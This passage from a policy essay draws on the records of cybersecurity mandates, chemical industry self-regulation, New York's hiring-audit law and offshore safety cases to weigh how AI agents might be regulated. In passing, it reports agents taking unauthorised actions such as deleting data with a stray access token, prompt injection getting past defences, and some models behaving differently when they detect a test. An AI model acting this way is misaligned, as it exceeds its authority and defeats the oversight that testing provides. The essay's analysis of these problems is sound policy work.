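CISA's data also suggest that the order worked. SecurityWeek's *Faster Patching Pace Validates CISA's KEV Catalog Initiative* reports that listed flaws left open for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies and by 31% at local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. These figures measure change over time, so the gap doesn't simply reflect agencies having patched faster to begin with. If the public list alone would have produced a fall of about 31% at agencies, the order might account for much of the remaining fall.

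The order probably sped up repairs, but 15 points is a rough estimate of its effect, and other explanations remain possible. CISA watches federal agencies much more closely than other organisations. One of its officials said it could see flaws at 102 agencies in real time, according to The Record. Edwards also found that organisations with more employees fix flaws faster, and federal agencies tend to be large. Bitsight's scans covered only about a fifth of the catalogue and could detect only flaws visible from the internet.

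Like the water figures, these measure precautions rather than break-ins. They are still better evidence of safety, because an agency that fixes a vulnerability attackers are using removes a known danger, while writing a policy may not remove any.

The order achieved this without penalties. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that agencies had to report their progress but faced no punishment for missing a deadline. Having to report may have been enough, though it might work less well on private companies, whose managers do not answer to the government that issues the order.

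Other mandates on the same agencies have worked less well. According to Starks, government auditors say agencies have not completed required security steps for operational technology, and a coalition is urging CISA to issue a binding directive on that too. One plausible reason is that CISA can detect an unpatched web server from outside, while someone has to visit a building to check how its heating controls are connected.

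On 10 June 2026, CISA issued an order replacing those of 2019 and 2021 (CISA, 2026). According to ExecutiveGov, the deadline for dealing with a flaw depends on whether the system is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attack can be fully automated and how much control an attacker would gain. For the worst combinations, agencies have three days to fix the system, disable it or take it off the internet. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that agencies get two weeks for many other flaws and up to two months for the least serious. CISA gave hackers' use of AI as one reason for the change.

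According to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the order does not bind federal contractors, but agencies must review their contracts with companies that run or support their systems. Many agencies will probably miss the new deadlines at first, because they met one-week deadlines for critical flaws only about half the time. The option to disconnect a system should help, since an agency can do that before testing an update.

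### Five basic controls in Britain

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme prescribes methods but is voluntary for most organisations, a combination often overlooked in the debate about AI agents. Since 2014 it has certified organisations that have five controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on users' access and protection against malware. The government requires suppliers to hold the certificate for some of its contracts.

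Such, Ciholas and colleagues (2019), in *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, assessed how well the controls would protect small businesses' networks against 200 vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit over the internet. They concluded that the controls would fully or partly protect against nearly all of them. This is strong evidence that a short list of controls can deal with common attacks if a company follows it properly. The study does not cover attackers who develop their own tools, or companies that hold the certificate but let the controls lapse, a problem discussed in a later section.

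British officials also cite insurance data in which organisations with the controls made 92% fewer claims. Claims are a much more direct measure of harm than lists of activities. But the organisations were not a random sample. A company that gets certified probably also trains its staff and tests its backups, so it might have had a good record without the scheme. The true effect of the controls is therefore probably smaller than 92%, perhaps much smaller.

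### Studies that compare types of regulation

In *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (2014), the legal scholar David Thaw compared two kinds of American cybersecurity law. Federal rules for healthcare and finance require firms to assess their own risks and write a security programme. State data breach laws are more directive and specify what a company must do after losing personal information. Thaw interviewed companies' heads of information security, analysed data on reported breaches, and concluded that the two kinds of law worked better together than either did alone.

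A plausible explanation for this result is that state breach laws commonly exempt encrypted data, so a company that encrypts its laptops avoids the embarrassment of notifying customers when an employee loses one. That gives even a reluctant company a clear reason to buy encryption. A duty to plan is meant to catch dangers that breach laws don't cover, such as a former contractor's account that still works, but the exemption gives companies much less reason to deal with these.

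However, Thaw's breach data are weak evidence of causation. Before states passed these laws, many companies could keep a breach quiet, so the laws changed how many breaches became public and perhaps also how many occurred. Hospitals and banks also differ from the companies outside the federal rules in what they store and who wants to steal it. The interviews help explain how managers responded, but managers may not know which law prevented a breach.

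*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Juhee Kwon and M. Eric Johnson, 2014) offers better support for the voluntary approach. It compares security spending by American healthcare organisations before a breach with spending in response to one. Organisations that invested beforehand had fewer failures later, but the benefit was smaller when outside pressure, such as regulation, prompted the investment. This may be because a hospital preparing for an inspection buys whatever the inspector looks for, rather than what would fix the weak points it has found itself.

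This study is observational too, and hospitals that invest voluntarily may simply have better managers. It also measures the value of each investment, not the total effect of a mandate. Suppose that a voluntary investment prevents three breaches and a compulsory one prevents only one. If 20 out of 100 hospitals would invest voluntarily, they prevent 60 breaches, and forcing the other 80 to invest prevents 80 more. A mandate could still do harm if it led the 20 careful hospitals to drop their own plans and copy the official list. The study therefore supports letting capable organisations go beyond a required minimum in their own way, but it is weak evidence against having a minimum.

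### What carries over to AI agents

Agents run on ordinary software, so some of this evidence applies to them directly. The servers that host them need updates, and if CISA lists a flaw in a program used to build agents, federal agencies will have to fix it by the deadline, as with any other listed flaw.

A similar catalogue for faults specific to AI agents would work for only some of them. CISA lists a flaw only when there is a known way to fix it or reduce the danger. A stray access token meets this condition because its owner can cancel it in minutes. Prompt injection mostly doesn't, because determined attackers still get past the available defences. An organisation ordered to fix prompt injection within three days would in many cases have to switch the agent off.

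Many of an agent's faults are also harder to detect from outside. PocketOS's agent found its token on a user's machine, where no internet scan would have picked it up. A regulator would have to make companies search their own machines and report what they found, so it would rely on the kind of self-reported data that makes the water figures hard to interpret. Cloud companies could supply some of this information instead, because they know which tokens exist and what each one permits.

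The success of a mandate also depends on how many organisations it covers. CISA dealt with about 100 agencies and TSA with about 100 pipeline operators, but far more businesses use coding agents. Cyber Essentials looks like a better model for those businesses because it has a short list of controls and a certificate that large customers can demand.

The items on the list would have to change, because most of the cybersecurity evidence is about keeping intruders out. Firewalls, updates and malware protection would not have stopped PocketOS's own agent from using a valid token. Limits on access would have helped, but only if they had covered stray tokens.

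NIST could also avoid repeating the long failure to measure adoption. If it publishes a voluntary framework for agents, a public body could offer help with using it and invite companies to apply, as the EPA did with water utilities. That body could help a randomly chosen half of the applicants immediately and the rest a year later. During that year, every applicant would record unauthorised deletions, payments and other harmful actions by its agents. Because both groups had asked for help, a difference between their records would be good evidence of what the help achieved. The trial would not cover companies that never apply, and the government would probably need the legal power to make those companies answer questions in order to learn about them.

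## When compliance exists only on paper

Many of the cybersecurity figures count policies, contract clauses and activities that organisations reported about themselves. These counts can rise while security stays the same. Paper compliance, also called compliance theatre, means meeting a requirement with documents or certificates without changing practice. Supporters of flexible frameworks expect it from checklists, while supporters of binding rules expect it from self-written plans, and there is evidence for both views.

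### How it happens

Suppose a large customer will buy from a start-up only if the start-up "manages its agents' permissions". The start-up writes a two-page policy and hires an assessor, who confirms that the policy has an owner and a review date and issues a certificate. Nobody checks the laptop where the agent runs, which holds a token that gives access to the start-up's whole cloud account. If the agent later deletes something, the start-up doesn't have to tell the assessor, so the deletion doesn't affect the next certificate.

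None of this requires anyone to be dishonest. The customer kept the requirement vague so that it would fit many suppliers. The assessor read documents because that is cheaper than searching laptops, and an assessor who fails too many clients may lose business. The start-up's managers may sincerely believe that staff follow the policy. The certificate would mean more if the assessor had tried the token, or if buyers could see how often certified companies lose data.

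Checklists and self-written plans fail in different ways. When someone else writes the checklist, a company under pressure aims to satisfy each item rather than achieve its purpose, for example by keeping logs that nobody reads. A company that writes its own plan can leave out problems that would be expensive to fix, or write a good plan and then ignore it.

| Requirement | How a company can meet it on paper | A check that would expose this |
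|---|---|---|
| Checklist: log every action the agent takes | The logs exist, but nobody can interpret them | Ask staff to reconstruct one of last week's deletions |
| Checklist: a person approves risky actions | Staff click "approve" without reading | Insert a harmless dummy command that they ought to refuse |
| Plan: assess what the agent could damage | The assessment covers only the test environment | Search the machines for tokens that reach further |
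| Plan: prepare for incidents | The response plan sits in a folder | Run a drill without warning |

If a company checks off a control that it hasn't really put in place, an inspector can usually find out by testing that control. A weak plan is harder to catch because the inspector has to think of what the company left out.

### Security technology in hospitals

American hospitals work under federal rules on patient data security, but they have some choice in how thoroughly they put security into practice. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) describes adoption as "symbolic" when it is mostly for show and "substantive" when a hospital builds the technology into its routines. Adoption would be symbolic, for example, if a hospital installed a security tool but never trained anyone to use it.

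The study combined records on more than 5,000 hospitals with records of 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013. For each hospital and year, the researchers counted how many security technologies the hospital had adopted, up to ten. Across the whole sample, hospitals with more technology had more breaches, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Hospitals with more data to steal probably buy more protection, and those with better monitoring may notice more break-ins, so the result doesn't mean that security software causes breaches.

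A statistical model then sorted the hospitals into two groups by how their risk of a breach changed over time. The risk stayed roughly flat after 2006 in one group but climbed steeply in the other, and by 2013 the predicted chance of a breach was about 38 percentage points higher in the high-risk group. More security technology was associated with a faster rise in that group but made no significant difference to the trend in the low-risk group. Angst and colleagues interpret the high-risk hospitals as symbolic adopters. These hospitals tended to be smaller, older, for-profit or faith-based, and slower to take up new technology.

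The researchers did not observe whether staff used the tools, so "symbolic" is their interpretation. The model formed the groups from breach records, so using symbolic adoption to explain why one group had more breaches would be circular. A small hospital with a tight budget could have tried hard and still ended up in the high-risk group. The researchers had predicted most of the group's characteristics from theory, which partly supports their interpretation, though they wrongly expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic adopters.

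The study better supports the narrower claim that the number of security products a hospital owns is a poor indicator of how safe it is. An inspector who relied on that number would have learned almost nothing about which hospitals were likely to have security problems. A rule for AI agents could easily have the same flaw if it counted filters and dashboards without testing what the agent can access.

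### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The best-studied voluntary scheme of this kind is Responsible Care, which the main American chemical trade association created in October 1989 and made a condition of membership. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people earlier in the decade. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

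*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, whose members adopted ten principles and six codes together containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required "ongoing reduction" of waste and pollution but did not specify how much. A company could in theory comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The trade association that ran the program had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

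This seems likely to produce compliance only on paper, but outsiders could check the results. The Environmental Protection Agency had collected reports of toxic releases from individual factories since 1987, and King and Lenox used the reports for 3,606 facilities through 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated the normal emissions for a facility of each size and branch of the industry. A facility's score was the difference between its actual and expected emissions, so size alone did not make a plant look worse.

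Companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same line of business. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members by this measure. That difference lost statistical significance when the researchers controlled for lasting differences between firms, so they caution against concluding that the programme slowed members' improvement, but they are more confident that it did not speed it up. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could have truthfully reported progress almost every year while doing no better than a non-member.

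King and Lenox explain how a scheme like this can do harm. Without it, each company responds to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders can learn something from the differences. Once every member has the same badge, heavy polluters can use it as a "smoke screen" to look like everyone else, so the companies with the worst records have the most to gain from joining.

But those companies might also join because they want help. If their plants are unusually hard to clean up, members will improve slowly even if the programme is useful. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate these possibilities using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local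 pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme too. That pressure does not directly affect pollution in Louisiana, so a change in pollution there is better evidence of what membership does.

They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with similar plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of cuts. The exact figure is uncertain. The earlier draft, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution relative to the size of a plant's workforce, found increases of 7–9%, and only in some of its analyses. The method also assumes that Dow would not transfer cleaner technology from New Jersey to Louisiana. Neither version of the paper found that the programme reduced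 pollution on average.

The programme did seem to prevent accidents, even though it had no outside certification and no real penalties. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. A different statistical method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants.

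A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and stops production, while routine emissions mostly harm people nearby. This fits Coglianese and Lazer's model of planning, in which firms carry out the parts of a plan that benefit them. By the same logic, a company with a voluntary plan for its agents will probably protect its own database more carefully than other people's.

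Responsible Care may also have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed other chemical companies less after the industry formed a self-regulatory body. Outsiders may have had good reason to trust the other firms more, or their membership alone may have been reassuring.

The association later made third-party certification compulsory for members. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared member and non-member facilities, 1,136 in all, before and after the requirement began in 2005. Certification had no statistically significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement, and members may already have made the easiest changes.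 The result is still evidence against the idea that adding an outside certifier is enough to make a voluntary scheme work.

### New York City's hiring law

Responsible Care was voluntary, but New York City has had similar trouble with a binding law. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

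The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply.

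The law is precise about the calculation but leaves employers to judge whether they have to do it. It covers a tool only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, the employer must rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor or use it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can have different obligations because they describe their hiring process differently.

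For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers do not conclude that the other employers broke the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the law. Outsiders cannot tell why a document is missing. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance", and it also prevents anyone from measuring whether the law has reduced discrimination.

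Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, but publishing an audit with bad results could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs much more. Nearly all the impact ratios they found were above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, or employers with worse results may have decided not to publish them.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours finding 116 published audits, which they believe were all that were public up to early November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although an industry report found that more than 98% used software to track applicants. Some employers posted each year's audit at the same web address, which erased the earlier results.

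Many audits also lacked data on applicants' race or sex, which can change the result. In the example above, suppose another 50 applicants had not stated their sex and the tool rejected all of them. If they were all women, the tool advanced 40 of 150 women, and the ratio falls from 0.8 to about 0.53. If they were all men, women did better than men. The published ratio would be 0.8 in both cases. Gerchick and colleagues conclude that many tools could be below the 0.8 threshold once missing data is taken into account.

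City officials seldom caught these problems. The state comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. Even with a working hotline, few applicants could know whether a tool had rejected them or whether the law applied to it.

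The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including asking some employers to demonstrate their tools. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and is generally enforcing the city's laws more aggressively. Demonstrations would let officials check an employer's description of its hiring process against what the software does, though officials would first have to find the employers that have published nothing.

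A law on agents could prevent part of this problem by using facts that an inspector can observe to define which agents it covers. A company would find it much harder to dispute that its agent "can delete customers' records" than that it "substantially affects customers". The EU's AI Act is open to similar avoidance because companies classify most systems themselves.

### What AI developers disclose and promise

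Developers publish little about their agents' safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) collected what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public about them. For 25 agents, the developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 they disclosed no testing by outsiders. Only four agents had their own system card, a document describing a system's risks and tests.

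The index measures disclosure, so it has the same limitation as the search for hiring audits. A developer may test its agent thoroughly and publish nothing, perhaps because the results would help attackers. But a customer choosing between two agents cannot tell that developer from one that ran no tests. A system card for the underlying model is only a partial substitute, because the agent's risks also depend on the tools and permissions the developer adds.

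AI companies have a mixed record of keeping their promises to governments. In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing before release and protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

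The scores reflect only what companies had made public, and a company that guards its model weights well may have good reason not to explain how. The low scores are therefore poor evidence that the weights were badly protected. They do show that most signatories had given the public no way to tell whether they had kept their promise to secure the weights.

Developers have not done much better on later scorecards. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, had a panel of experts grade eight of them. The highest overall grade was a C+. Such panels have to judge which safeguards matter most, and an institute with different priorities might rank the companies differently. Developers also get credit for publishing policies, so a company can raise its grade by publishing more without changing what it does.

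### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can also keep its documents consistent with its conduct by changing the documents. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved. The commitment was voluntary and one of the strictest an AI developer had made. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

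Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It also said that the science of testing models had not produced the clear danger thresholds Anthropic had hoped for. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces the old commitment with public safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, some of them with outside review.

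Critics reply that a promise to pause has value only when pausing would hurt the company, and that Anthropic withdrew the promise as that situation came closer. They add that competition in 2026 was no surprise, since Anthropic already had many competitors when it wrote the policy. Chris Painter of METR warned in *Time* magazine that without fixed thresholds, risk could rise in small steps, none of them large enough to make the company stop.

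Anthropic's argument about competition may well be correct. If so, it is a reason to bind all developers at once and to expect little from any voluntary promise that would put a company behind its competitors. Its argument about measurement is harder to address through legislation, because a legal threshold would require the same missing science.

Withdrawing the promise openly was more honest than keeping it on the website and ignoring it, so this was not strictly paper compliance. But it exposes a weakness in laws that hold companies to their own plans. California's SB 53 lets a developer change its safety framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer can therefore legally remove an inconvenient commitment, unless the law also sets a minimum that every plan must contain.

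### The defence of written plans

Supporters of written plans can point out that the public learned of Anthropic's change only because the original commitment was in writing. A developer that had never promised to pause had nothing to withdraw, so it avoided that criticism. Plans also help employees object to a decision, since "this breaks our own policy" is a stronger complaint than "this worries me". And a company that misleads customers about its safety practices may face legal action for deception, even if the practices were voluntary.

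King and Lenox list three ways a scheme without penalties might still work: members can shame those who lag, staff can absorb new values, and companies can teach each other better methods. The fall in accidents at chemical plants suggests some of this happened. Some of New York's auditors have also said that preparing for an audit got their clients to document their AI systems and discuss how to use them responsibly.

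Voluntary commitments can also serve as a starting point for law. The Federation of American Scientists says they can be made quickly and involve the companies that will have to follow the rules. But it objects to leaving them in place indefinitely, which it warns could produce "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability". The value of a plan therefore depends partly on whether anyone intends to build on it. A plan can do harm if legislators treat it as proof that they don't need to act.

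### Outside testing, penalties and published incidents

Outside testing works better when the tester examines the system itself. The federal orders on software flaws seem to have worked without fines, partly because officials could scan agencies' computers. New York's law required independent auditors and carried fines, but the audits relied on incomplete data and the city mostly read summaries. For an agent, a tester would try the forbidden deletion instead of reading the policy against it. Such tests also have weaknesses. For example, some models behave differently when they detect a test. A safety case can also become a formality, like any other document.

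An auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and the companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 will hire their own auditors. A regulator could instead assign auditors at random from an approved list and pay them from a common fund that the companies contribute to. This would cost the companies about the same and remove most of the pressure to be lenient.

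Despite New York's fine of $1,500 a day, an employer that posted no audit had little reason to expect an inspection. The nuclear industry is a more encouraging example. American power companies run their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, backed by the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. King and Lenox report that the institute twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They suggest that the threat of being reported partly explains why the institute succeeded where Responsible Care struggled. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, which may explain some of the institute's success.

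Without published incident reports, nobody can tell whether the other measures are working. The law required every large chemical plant to report its releases, whether or not its owner had joined Responsible Care, so economists could show that members polluted no less than other companies. King and Lenox note that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. The same is true of AI agents today. If companies had to report every unauthorised deletion or payment by an agent, along with the certificates they held at the time, a researcher could compare certified companies with the rest. The reports would need some outside check, for example against cloud providers' logs, because a company that fakes its safety policy may also leave out its accidents.

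## What worked in hazardous industries and buildings

Some older industries have the accident records that AI agents lack. Governments have also regulated these industries in most of the ways now proposed for agents, from requiring companies to install a particular device to setting broad goals that companies may meet however they like.

### Railroad couplers and steamboat boilers

In the 1880s, American railroad workers joined freight cars by standing between them and fitting a pin through an iron link as the cars came together. They often lost fingers or hands. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) reports that in 1893, accidents of all kinds injured one in nine trainmen and killed one in 115.

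Eli Janney had patented a safer coupler in 1873 that worked like two hands hooking together. The association of car-fleet managers recommended his design in 1887, but Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World* reports that less than a tenth of the country's nearly one million freight cars had safety couplers by 1888. Railroads exchanged freight cars constantly, so a new coupler was of little use until other companies fitted it too, and each waited for the rest. But one year is a short trial for a voluntary standard, and Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, says that railroads began installing the equipment after 1888 because it also raised productivity.

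In 1893 Congress banned railroad cars without automatic couplers from interstate traffic after 1 January 1898. The rule was prescriptive, but it specified what the coupler had to do and left the design to the industry. Workers had to be able to release it without going between the cars. Each violation carried a $100 fine, and a railroad that broke the law could no longer argue that an injured worker had accepted the risk. Only 68% of cars had safety couplers by mid-1898, and the regulator extended the deadline to August 1900. By 1910 the figure was 99.3%, according to Webb's *The Economics Of Railroad Construction*.

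McDonald's yearly counts of coupling accidents give these rates.

| Year | Killed per 1,000 trainmen | Injured per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1897 | 0.91 | 29.1 |
| 1899 | 1.01 | 28.3 |
| 1902 | 0.63 | 10.9 |
| 1908 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

The largest fall in deaths came between 1893 and 1894, years before the deadline and during an economic depression, so the deadline probably doesn't explain it. The injury rate is better evidence of the deadline's effect. It barely moved between 1897 and 1899, then fell by more than 60% by 1902, as the last railroads converted. Aldrich's figures show that coupling deaths per trainman fell by 35% in America between 1895 and 1901, and by 11% in Britain, where the Act did not apply. The Act probably sped up a change that had already begun and forced the slowest companies to complete it.

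Steamboats are a better test of enforcement because Congress regulated their boilers twice. The 1838 law required inspections every six months but didn't tell inspectors what to look for, and the inspectors' only income was a $5 fee from the owner of each boat. The 1852 law required federal inspectors to fill each boiler with water once a year and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working level.

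Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, found no significant effect from the 1838 law. After the 1852 law, explosions per passenger and crew mile were well below the level predicted from earlier trends, by 77% in 1853 and 42% in 1860. Boats had been getting safer since the 1820s as pumps and gauges improved, and the forecast allows for that trend but not for any sudden advance around 1852. Langlois and colleagues suggest that government research on why boilers burst may ultimately have done more for safety than regulation did. Still, the contrast between the two laws is further evidence for testing the equipment itself.

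### Britain's move from rules to goals

A rule about couplers works because every freight car has the same problem, but workplaces vary, and by the 1970s Britain had hundreds of detailed safety regulations for them. In 1972 a committee led by Lord Robens, a former chairman of the National Coal Board, reported that there was too much safety law and that it encouraged people to think of safety as the inspectors' job. The Health and Safety at Work Act, which followed in 1974, gave employers a general duty to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", supported by codes of practice and a new regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

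Deaths of employees at work in Britain fell from 651 in 1974 to well under 200 a year recently, but the country also closed most of its mines and many of its factories. Aldrich points out that the move from dangerous jobs to safer ones explains part of the long-run improvement in every advanced country.

Offshore oil kept a more detailed set of rules, under a government department that also promoted oil production. On 6 July 1988, a crew on the Piper Alpha platform started a pump without knowing that other workers had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas condensate leaked and exploded, and 167 men died. The platform had a permit system to prevent this mistake, but staff did not follow it properly. A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations, according to Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Process Safety Thirty Years After Piper Alpha Disaster*. The main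 one was to require every operator to submit a safety case. Since regulations made in 1992, it has been an offence to run an installation without a safety case that HSE has accepted.

### How an offshore safety case works

The operator starts by describing the installation and listing everything that could cause a major accident, such as a gas leak, a collision with a ship or a helicopter crash. It estimates how often each of these might happen and how many people it might kill. It then sets out the safeguards, the evidence that they work and the plan for getting people off the platform if the safeguards fail. Finally, it has to show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

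Suppose engineers expect one serious gas leak every 20 years at a pump on a platform, a 1 in 50 chance that the gas ignites, and ten deaths if it does. The expected toll is 10 ÷ (20 × 50), or 0.01 deaths a year. An automatic valve that halved that toll over the platform's remaining 20 years would prevent 0.1 deaths on average. If the operator values preventing one death at £2 million, the valve is worth £200,000. Under British law, the operator can refuse to install it only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The operator would probably have to buy the valve at £300,000, but not at £5 million.

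HSE's specialists read the case and question the operator before deciding whether to accept the case. They can then inspect the platform against what the operator wrote. An independent engineer must also check that safety-critical equipment is suitable and in good condition. The operator must review the whole case at least every five years and resubmit it before making a major change. The operator, not HSE, remains responsible for the platform's safety after the case is accepted.

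The calculation needs a believable figure for how often pumps leak. Offshore engineers can get one from decades of records, but a company writing a safety case for a coding agent would mostly have to guess how often agents find stray access tokens.

### What the leak figures show

Acheampong and colleagues at the University of Aberdeen found a statistically significant fall in oil and gas leaks across the British industry between 1995 and 2011, after allowing for each installation's age, type, location and water depth. Energy Voice, a trade publication, puts the average fall at 3.2% a year, which would add up to about 40% over the period. It also reports that, according to the researchers, very little earlier work had tested the link between the new rules and safety.

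The study has no comparison group, because every operator had to write a safety case. The leak counts in Energy Voice's report start in 1992, when the regulations came in, so they can't show whether leaks were already falling. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* was favourable overall but acknowledged that other factors had contributed, including the industry's own efforts after the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people.

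Serious leaks have continued to fall, though not steadily. Liability Risk and Insurance's *HSE figures on offshore oil and gas leaks* gives 61 major or significant releases in 2008/09, 85 in 2009/10 and 73 in 2010/11. *Hydrocarbon Releases* (2026), from the industry's trade association, OEUK, shows 19 significant releases and no major ones in 2025, followed by one major release in early 2026. Releases fell by about three-quarters between 2010/11 and 2025, but British oil and gas production roughly halved over the same period.

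A low count can also hide safety problems. Minutes published by HSE (2025) record that leaks rose in 2024 and that some significant gas releases received a lower classification because of where they happened or because they were unlikely to escalate. At the same meeting, a union representative said that backlogged maintenance was not getting done and that workers were afraid to raise concerns. OEUK's *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025), by contrast, reports that the backlog fell in 2024. According to Astutis, a training company, nobody died offshore that year, but HSE inspectors rated 30% of the topics they assessed as poor or worse.

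Operators also still make the kind of mistake that destroyed Piper Alpha. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) says that failure to isolate equipment is one of the main causes of leaks and that inspectors still find serious failings. Punishment can be slow, as when a Scottish court heard a case in November 2025 over a 2017 leak on Shell's Brent Charlie platform, according to HSE's *Shell UK fined £560,000 following major hydrocarbon release* (2025). The safety case regime probably helped reduce leaks, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the couplers.

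### The Nimrod Review and the Norwegian audit

On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

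BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fatal hazard was in both groups, according to a summary of the review in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*. Those involved had assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years must be safe, so the analysis became a formality.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the Nimrod safety case had little to do with the aircraft. He recalls that officials signed it off during a slide presentation on a warm afternoon. None of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had helped to write it, and few knew it existed. He found similar faults in other military safety cases. Consultants wrote long documents that gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and they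 set out to prove that the equipment was safe instead of looking for ways it might not be. Auditors checked the procedure but seldom asked whether the argument was sound.

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable". He wanted the military to write short ones itself, with help from front-line staff, and to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. He also notes that Lord Cullen heard many of the same complaints about railway safety cases after a fatal train crash in London. An AI agent's developer could easily repeat these problems by producing a long safety case that the engineers who set the agent's permissions never read.

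Norway's offshore industry is a more recent test of whether regulators follow up. Norwegian law also sets goals, but companies run their own control systems and the regulator, now called Havtil, does not approve a safety case. In January 2019 Norway's auditor general criticised the regulator for not making sure that companies had fixed the problems it found, and for being slow to use its stronger powers. A defender of the system could reply that companies are supposed to check their own corrections, and that a regulator who rechecks everything takes that responsibility away from them. The auditors also relied on a few cases that may not be typical, including the troubled Goliat platform.

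The accident figures don't settle the dispute. Havtil reports no fatal accidents offshore in 2025 and 34 near-misses that could have become major accidents. That is a respectable record for a dangerous industry, but the number of such near-misses has been roughly stable since 2013. The auditors' criticism is convincing on at least one point. A regulator that lets companies choose their own methods has to check afterwards whether those methods work.

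### New Zealand's leaking homes

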